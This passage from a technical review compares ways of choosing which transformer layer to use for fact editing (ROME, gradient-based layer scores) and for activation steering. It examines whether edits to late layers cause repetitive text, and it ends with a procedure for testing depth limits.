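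The failure at the last layer is expected, because ROME changes the MLP's output at the subject, and no attention follows the final MLP to carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Unless the prompt ends with the subject, the search for v* can do almost nothing to change that prediction. Standard ROME experiments therefore can't show whether a successful weight edit at the last layer would cause a loop.

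Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information stored in earlier or later layers. A fact may be stored in layers 16 to 20 and still be changed by an edit to layer 6, because all these layers add to the same residual stream. Tracing can therefore correctly identify where information is stored and still be a poor guide to where to intervene.

### Editing every layer

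If tracing doesn't identify the best layer, researchers can try editing each one. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, did this for GPT-2 XL, Llama2-7B and Gemma3-12B, mainly with r-ROME, on five datasets of facts. They found the layer where the edit succeeded most fully for each fact, and the single layer with the best average for each dataset. They call a layer "golden" if using it for every fact works nearly as well as choosing the best layer for each fact.

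Editing one fixed layer mostly worked about as well as choosing a layer separately for each fact. Rewrite accuracy is the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly. On one set of questions, GPT-2 XL reached 0.9993 with a fixed layer and 1.0000 with separate choices. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, a set of biographies with long answers, where Gemma reached 0.85 with a fixed layer and 0.93 with separate choices. In 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

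The next table lists the best fixed layers, counting from 0. The overall score averages all the measures a dataset supports. Only three datasets support fluency, so the fluency column has three entries.

| Model | Layers in model | Best for rewrite accuracy | Best overall | Best for fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 15, 17, 18, 19, 19 | 16, 16, 17, 21, 37 | 6, 13, 46 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 4, 10, 12, 13, 19 | 3, 7, 12, 14, 16 | 3, 4, 6 |
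| Gemma3-12B | 48 | 13, 13, 18, 19, 35 | 11, 15, 19, 21, 41 | 32, 32, 35 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that good layers depend on the model and hardly on the data. For rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL, the best layers are close together. The best layers in the overall column vary much more, with Gemma's ranging from 11 to 41. A weaker form of the conclusion can still hold, because many layers perform almost equally well. Choosing a layer using facts from a different dataset, rather than a matching one, changed rewrite accuracy by only about 0.018 on average.

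### Edits in the last fifth of the model

Late weight edits can work well. In Gemma3-12B, editing layer 41, at a relative depth of 88%, gave the best overall score on one dataset. Editing layer 40 gave the highest accuracy on reworded prompts, 0.93 and 0.94, on the two datasets that include them. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found rewrite scores above 96% at layer 25 of 28.

The fluency results don't show that late edits cause repetition either. Datta and colleagues generated text from each edited model with greedy decoding and calculated the usual fluency score from the text's n-gram entropies. They rescaled the score so that, for each model and dataset, 0 is the most repetitive output and 1 the least. The table gives the highest average score at any single layer.

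| Model | WikiBio | WikiCounterfact | WikiRecent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.893 (layer 6) | 0.916 (layer 46) | 0.910 (layer 13) |
| Llama2-7B | 0.860 (layer 6) | 0.884 (layer 3) | 0.880 (layer 4) |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.718 (layer 35) | 0.597 (layer 32) | 0.603 (layer 32) |

Because the scores are rescaled, they can be compared between layers but not between models. Surprisingly, on WikiCounterfact, a dataset of false statements to insert, editing layer 46 of GPT-2 XL, the second-to-last, gave the least repetitive text of all 48 layers. This is probably not due to chance, since layer 45 came out best in a separate small sample of the same dataset.

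However, a high fluency score can also mean that the edit barely changed the model. On WikiBio, editing the layer that causal tracing selected in GPT-2 XL gave a fluency of 0.893, tied for the highest of any layer, but a rewrite accuracy of only 0.69, compared with 0.83 at the best layer. In the extreme case, editing GPT-2 XL's final layer left at least 99.5% of predictions on unrelated prompts unchanged in every dataset, which is consistent with the edit doing almost nothing. Edits at layer 46 may also be weak, because only one attention step remains to carry their effect to the answer.

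Hase and colleagues provide a second measure of side effects. For each subject, they had the unedited GPT-J write five short texts from an opening such as "Paris is a", then measured how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on them. Edits to later layers generally raised it less. A model stuck in a loop would usually predict such texts badly, so this is evidence against late weight edits being generally dangerous, although they didn't measure repetition itself.

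Datta and colleagues could separate safe edits from weak ones by comparing fluency across layers using only the edits that succeeded. For the final layer, they would need prompts that end with the subject, so that the edit can affect the answer.

### Choosing a layer from gradients

Editing every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut called Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). For each layer's MLP weights, they calculate two gradients. The gradient g shows how to change the weights to affect the model's loss on the old answer, and g′ does the same for the new answer. The layer's score is their inner product, summed over a small sample of facts:

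φ = Σ g·g′

Editors exclude layers with extreme values, then choose the remaining layer with the highest score. A layer scores high only if both gradients are large and point in similar directions.

Their justification is that a higher score guarantees that a small weight change is enough to lower the loss on the new answer. For a small update, the shortest change that lowers this loss by δ has length δ/‖g′‖. Since g·g′ can't exceed ‖g‖·‖g′‖, this length is at most δG/φ, where G is the largest ‖g‖ in any layer. But the guarantee covers only the shortest gradient step, and ROME calculates its update differently. The disabling edits show that an algorithm's actual update can be far larger than necessary.

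To check that the score does better than chance, Datta and colleagues compared it with three randomly chosen layers in each model, using the question dataset.

| Model | Selection | Rewrite accuracy | Accuracy on reworded prompts | Unrelated predictions unchanged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Random | 0.854 | 0.592 | 0.970 | 0.635 |
| GPT-2 XL | LGA | 0.985 | 0.815 | 0.954 | 0.711 |
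| Llama2-7B | Random | 0.958 | 0.812 | 0.989 | 0.831 |
| Llama2-7B | LGA | 0.963 | 0.899 | 0.993 | 0.862 |
| Gemma3-12B | Random | 0.820 | 0.769 | 0.799 | 0.709 |
| Gemma3-12B | LGA | 0.954 | 0.880 | 0.774 | 0.782 |

LGA improved the overall score by 8.7% on average. In Llama2-7B, edits at random layers worked almost as well on the tested prompt, and LGA's gain came mainly from reworded prompts. In the other two models, edits at random layers disturbed unrelated predictions slightly less, presumably because some of those edits had less effect. Three layers is a small sample, and this dataset has no fluency measure, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a poor choice of layer makes a model repeat itself.

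Causal tracing also beat random choice overall in all three models, with scores of 0.694, 0.855 and 0.751. This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, because tracing can identify a reasonable region on average without identifying the best layer for a particular fact. LGA beat tracing by only about 2% on average across three editing methods in GPT-2 XL, but it ran 30 to 60 times faster than testing every layer.

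The choice of layer matters more when edits accumulate. Datta and colleagues made ten edits in a row to GPT-2 XL at the layer chosen by SaLEM, an older method that uses only the gradient for the new answer. On WikiCounterfact, 0.1% of predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same, compared with 49% at LGA's layer. Fluency, measured by entropy, fell only from 0.88 to 0.75, so it greatly understated the damage.

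## How are depth limits set for steering, and how well are they justified?

Many researchers choose the steering layer before they start. They may follow a rule of thumb, copy an earlier paper or use a layer for which they already have tools. Others try steering at each layer in turn and keep the best one, or predict the best layer from the model's activations. Few researchers in either group measure repetition, so a limit that works well for changing behaviour may be a poor guide to the depth at which steering starts to cause repetition.

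### Rules of thumb

One common rule is to steer only in the middle third of the model. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) used this rule as a baseline for testing ways to choose a layer. They steered five Llama and Qwen models towards six traits, such as conscientiousness. The score was the average probability that a model gave to whichever answer, Yes or No, matched the trait.

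Steering at a random layer from the middle third raised the score by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points in four models but lowered it by 0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B. Steering the final layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised its score from 64.3% to 71.8%.

The rule would also have failed in Srivastav's Qwen model. The middle third of its 24 layers is layers 9 to 16, but steering worked at layers 17 to 23.

*ReflCtrl* gives a better reason for skipping the first six and last six of 32 layers, since accuracy was highest with that range. But the method edits many layers at once, so skipping twelve also cut the number of edits from 32 to 20, and accuracy may have improved because the combined edit was smaller. Skipping twelve middle layers instead would have tested this. In the Qwen model Srivastav used, skipping the same share of layers at the end would rule out layer 24, where editing caused looping, but also layers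 20 to 23, where editing worked.

### Layers chosen because the tools exist

Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at layer 20 of 28 because the steering vector came from a natural language autoencoder that worked only at that layer. This kind of autoencoder is a pair of models that translates activations into text and back. Vitenko took the depth of about 70% from earlier work on such autoencoders. Trying another layer would have meant training a new pair, and about 900,000 text positions were used to train the first. The results show that steering works at about 70% depth, but they don't show whether it works better there than at other depths.

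Sparse autoencoders restrict the choice in the same way. Suri and colleagues, for example, steered only at three layers for which they had autoencoders, none in the last fifth of the model. The researchers who studied resistance to steering moved their layer-50 features to layer 33 after seeing the results.

Moving a vector between layers is risky because the direction that represents a concept changes with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 models. At each layer, Henry took the difference between the average activations on sentences that express a concept and on sentences that don't. Henry also measured how well each layer separates the two groups by dividing the distance between their averages by the typical spread within a group.

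Separation rises and falls with depth, and Henry divided each model into regions at the low points. The concept's direction at the first layer of a region had an average cosine similarity of 0.285 (an angle of about 73 degrees) with its direction at the last layer. Estimation error alone would have lowered the similarity only to about 0.97.

### A threshold at 85% depth

Henry used these regions to decide where to ablate a concept, that is, remove its direction from the stream. One option was the layer where separation peaks. The other was what Henry calls the handoff layer, which is the first layer after the region, or the model's last layer if the region runs to the end.

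The handoff layer gave better results in 341 of 493 comparisons. Against control layers at matching depths, it did better in only 263 of 493, about what chance would give. Henry concludes that the advantage came from using later layers, not from the handoff point itself.

Henry uses an "adaptive width rule" near the end of the model, which changes how many layers the ablation covers if the handoff layer lies beyond 85% of the model's depth. The rule applied in 79 cases and improved probe quality in 60 of them, by an average of 7.4 points. The average gain across all cases was about 4.6 points, so the other 19 must have lost about 4.4 points on average.

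This supports treating very late ablations differently, but it doesn't justify the exact threshold. The figures cover only cases beyond 85%, so a threshold of 80% or 90% might have worked as well. They also measure probe quality, not the text the model writes.

The problem near the end of the model may not occur in all models either. Henry found that ablations close to the final layer overshot in both GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 Medium has twice as many layers, so Henry attributes the problem to the GPT-2 family rather than to depth.

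### Steering at every layer

In a layer sweep, researchers steer at each layer in turn, measure the effect on the same questions and keep the best layer. The best-known example is *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which introduced CAA, a method that adds a vector at one layer to every token after the prompt. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the CAA researchers steered at every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and chose the layer with the largest effect. This rule excludes a late layer if steering there has a small effect, whether or not the resulting text is coherent.

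Later sweeps with CAA mostly favoured layers near or before the middle:

| Study | Model | Best layers | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) | Llama 3 8B | 15 | 47% |
| *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* | Llama 3 70B | 29 | 36% |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) | Llama 2 | 11–13 | 35–42% |
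| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Llama 3.1 | 12–16 | 39–52% |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Mistral | 13–15 | 42–48% |
| *How Far Can You Steer?* | Qwen2.5 | 17–19 | 63–70% |

The best layers in Qwen2.5 are clearly later than those in the other models, so a limit based on the Llama results would have excluded all of Qwen2.5's best layers. The best layer also depends on the behaviour. In Llama 2, it was layer 11 for survival instinct, layer 12 for sycophancy and layer 13 for the other five behaviours.

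The gap can be wider. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B in a task about months with vectors for two internal quantities. One vector worked in the intermediate layers (the researchers used layer 15) and the other only in later ones (they used layer 22).

Steering at a late layer can have no effect. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studied how a model guesses what a drug does from part of its name. At a strength of 5, steering with a direction learned at layer 8 changed 84% of the answers in one group of questions and 76% in another. A direction learned at layer 23 changed almost nothing. This result is a reason to avoid layer 23 for this task, but it isn't evidence that steering there is dangerous.

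Other edits fail because they damage the text. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* limits strengths to between −10 and 10 because the model wrote gibberish beyond that range. The 70-billion-parameter model tolerated high strengths better than the 8-billion-parameter one. Testing layers at a single strength can therefore rule out one layer because the edit is too weak there and another because it is too strong.

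A sweep needs a second score to detect damaged text. Many researchers, including those who developed persona vectors (a way of steering character traits), have another language model rate each output for coherence as well as for the target concept. They can then discard every setting below some level of coherence and choose the one with the strongest effect from the rest.

Without such a filter, a sweep can select a layer where editing makes the model repeat itself. In Srivastav's Qwen model, it would select layer 24, which had the best Chinese ratio. Ruling out layer 24 entirely would also be a mistake, because a weak edit there left the text fluent.

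### Predicting the layer from agreement between examples

A full sweep takes a lot of work because each combination of layer and strength requires new text and new ratings. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues tried to narrow the search in advance in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). Rank-1 steering uses a single vector.

They gave the model 100 questions, each with five pairs of opposing prompts, one encouraging the target concept and one discouraging it. At every layer, this gave 500 differences between activations at the last token of the prompt. The layer's alignment score is the average cosine similarity between these differences:

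A(l) = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

Here dᵢ is the i-th difference at layer l. A is 1 if all 500 differences point the same way and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. When A is close to 0, the average of the differences describes none of them well.

To test the score, Robertson and colleagues searched for good combinations of layer and steering strength for 20 concepts in each of three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each search ran up to 50 trials, using earlier results to choose the next combination, and covered either all layers or only the 15 with the highest alignment. They counted the trials needed to reach 95% of the best steering score found in that search.

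The search needed an average of 13.7 trials with all layers allowed and 8.2 with only the top 15, about 40% fewer, and the final score was practically the same. However, 15 layers is more than half of the 26 in the smallest model and less than a fifth of the 80 in the largest, so the restriction was much tighter in large models.

The shortcut noticeably reduced the final score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points in the worst case. Most of these failures occurred when alignment at the end of the prompt didn't match alignment in the generated answer. Robertson and colleagues suggest checking for this mismatch in advance and searching more layers when it occurs.

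This method improves on a fixed limit because the 15 layers can be at any depth and can differ between concepts. But a layer missing from the list isn't necessarily harmful. It has low alignment, and the search never tested it.

### Predicting the layer from the spread of examples

TopoSteer, proposed by Nguyen and colleagues, also starts from differences between paired examples, but it measures how spread out those differences are. It first rescales each coordinate of the activations so that layers are comparable, then calculates the differences. It treats each difference as a point and finds the shortest network that connects all the points. The length of this network is the layer's score, and TopoSteer chooses the layers with the highest scores.

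For example, the shortest network connecting points at 1, 2 and 4 on a line has length 3. Adding 10 to each point leaves that length unchanged. The score therefore doesn't depend on the average difference, which is the steering vector, and measures only how much the examples vary around it.

A second version first scales every difference to length one, so only their directions matter. Nguyen and colleagues compared both versions with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that favours layers where the two groups of activations are well separated and the differences agree in direction. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the matching answer when each method steers one layer.

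| Model | No steering | Random layer, middle third | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, length-one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama-8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

They also steered two and three layers at once, which gives 15 comparisons per version. They report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in ten, tied in one and lost in four. Those counts match the results for the length-one version, but the standard version won seven, tied one and lost seven.

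Even for the length-one version, most of the gain comes from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. The length-one version beat LayerNavigator by an average of 2.7 points over the 15 comparisons, but by only 0.5 points without that model. In Qwen2.5-3B, it selected the final layer for all six traits, whereas LayerNavigator selected layers about two-thirds of the way through.

This result counts against a general ban on steering the final layer. Steering there raised average perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6, while steering LayerNavigator's earlier layers raised it to 6.4. But perplexity can stay low when text loops, and the main score is based on a one-word answer, so neither measure rules out repetition in long text.

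The gain may also have little to do with the traits. If the vector enters after the final layer, it shifts the balance between Yes and No by about the same amount for every question. Suppose the unsteered model favors Yes, giving it a probability of 95% when Yes is the matching answer and 73% when No is. The matching answers then get 95% and 27%, an average of 61%. A vector that lowers the log-odds of Yes by 2 changes these to 73% each. The average rises by 12 points, but only because the model's bias toward Yes has shrunk. Scoring the questions whose matching answer is Yes separately from those whose matching answer is No would show whether this happened.

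Robertson and colleagues' score also seems to conflict with the length-one version of TopoSteer. The distance between two vectors of length one is

‖u − w‖ = √(2 − 2·cos(u, w))

Two points with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, while two with a cosine of 0.2 are 1.26 apart. When the examples agree more, the points are closer together, so the alignment score rises but the network generally gets shorter. The two methods would therefore tend to select opposite layers. Both sets of results can be correct, because the methods used different prompts and TopoSteer's rescaling changes the angles. But if the two scores rank the same model's layers in opposite orders, they can't both be reliable for choosing layers in general.

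A more basic reason to be careful with such scores is that a difference in activations need not affect the next token. *COMPASS* (2026) steered the attention heads whose activations best revealed whether a model would answer correctly, but this brought little or no improvement and sometimes made the answers worse. In work on editing facts, causal tracing similarly failed to predict the best layer for each fact.

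### Measuring the effect on existing transcripts

Researchers can measure an edit's effect without having the model write a new answer each time. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* does this with existing transcripts in which the target behaviour is absent. It adds a vector representing the behaviour to one layer at a time, at a strength of 1, and calculates the normalised indirect effect. Measures of this kind usually express how far the edit moves the model from not showing the behaviour towards showing it.

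The researchers then steer the block of five neighbouring layers with the highest total effect. They use a block because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers, so a single layer would have captured only part of it.

This method is still a layer sweep, but it takes less compute, and it measures cause and effect instead of relying on the geometry of the activations. It is less suited to setting depth limits because the text is already written, so the model can't fall into a loop. The layers with the largest effect could therefore include one where steering makes the model loop during generation.

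### Choosing a layer for each prompt

Setting a single limit also means assuming that the same layers suit every prompt. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this assumption with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about 13 behaviours. The researchers steered the models on each question at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and recorded the difference in log-probability between the target answer and the alternative. They fitted a straight line to these differences as a function of strength and defined "steerability" as its slope. A slope of 2 means that raising the strength by 1 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7.4.

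The best layer varied a lot between questions, from early in the model for some to late for others. On average, it was 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in the Llama model and 6.5 in the Qwen model. Using the best layer for each question would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

Those gains depend on already knowing the best layer for each question. To predict it, Gadgil and colleagues used a separate text-embedding model to convert each prompt into a vector. They then trained a small neural network to choose a layer based on that vector, using examples for which they had tried every layer. The table gives the results for CAA vectors.

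| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Share steered in the right direction, fixed layer | Share steered in the right direction, predicted layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.26 | 1.50 | 75% | 85% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.49 | 1.68 | 83% | 85% |

The predicted layers improved steerability by 19% and 12%, much less than the best layers would have. The method also generally helped when the researchers reworded the prompts, and it worked in the larger Qwen3-32B.

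Gadgil and colleagues effectively set a depth limit too. They stopped the predictor from choosing any layer that wasn't the best for at least one training example, and they describe steering at those layers as having no measurable effect. That doesn't follow, because a layer could be second best for every example and still work well.

They did check generated text for repetition. GPT-5.5 rated answers to open-ended questions about truthfulness and safety on a scale of 1 to 5 for fluency, repetition and coherence. Average ratings were above 4.5 with and without steering. But they steered at a strength of 1 and averaged over whichever layers the predictor had chosen, so the ratings don't show whether the late layers become unsafe to steer at higher strengths.

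Using activations to predict which layers to steer saved only 7.5 minutes across six traits in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. The standard version of TopoSteer, which predicts layers this way, averaged 78.9% and took 8.4 minutes. A related method, W2S-Multi, measures the effect of steering at candidate layers, and it averaged 81.3% and took 15.9 minutes. Direct measurement is often practical for short answers, though testing free text would take longer.

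### A procedure for setting a limit

A sweep justifies a depth limit only for the model, behaviour and range of strengths it covers. To find out whether late layers cause repetition, researchers could use the following procedure:

1. **Fix the other settings.** Use the same prompts, token positions and sampling settings throughout, with no repetition penalty. Generate at least 300 tokens per answer. Run the unsteered model first, because some small models loop without any edit.
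2. **Match the edits by size.** Compute a separate vector for each layer and scale it to several relative edit sizes, such as ρ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Report the angle between the vector and the stream as well.
3. **Include the last layer.** State whether the vector enters before or after the layer, and before or after the final normalisation.
4. **Measure three outcomes.** At every depth and size, record the target effect, the repeated n-gram rate and a coherence rating.
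5. **Add a control.** Repeat the test with random vectors of the same size.
6. **Confirm the limit on new prompts.** Choose it with one set of prompts and test it with another.

Researchers can also compare the vector's length with the natural change when the input changes. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) found that vectors as long as the natural change had little effect in the two cases they studied. The vectors they report as effective were 77 times as long in a Qwen model, where they produced 54% of the reference effect, and 26 times as long in a Llama model, where they produced 82%. Edits that large put the model in a state it may never reach on its own, and a small α can hide this.

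For a small model with 24 layers, running the procedure with five sizes and 50 prompts takes a moderate number of texts: 6,000, or 12,000 with random vectors. That is about 1% of the number Srivastav generated.

The full grid matters because a single strength can give the wrong answer. These invented results show how:

| Layer | Relative edit size ρ | Target effect | Repeated 4-gram rate |
|---|---|---|---|
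| 18 of 24 | 0.1 | 35% | 0.02 |
| 18 of 24 | 0.4 | 92% | 0.04 |
| 24 of 24 | 0.1 | 93% | 0.04 |
| 24 of 24 | 0.4 | 99% | 0.71 |

Steering layer 24 at ρ = 0.1 achieves the same effect as steering layer 18 at ρ = 0.4, with no more repetition. A researcher who tested only ρ = 0.4 would miss this and exclude layer 24. These results justify lowering the strength at layer 24 rather than excluding it. Exclusion would be justified if steering there made the model loop at every strength that produced a useful effect.

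Before applying such a limit to another model, researchers should at least repeat the test on its last few layers. In the Qwen model Srivastav tested, the last two layers behaved so differently that a limit off by one layer would have either allowed the loops or excluded a layer that worked.
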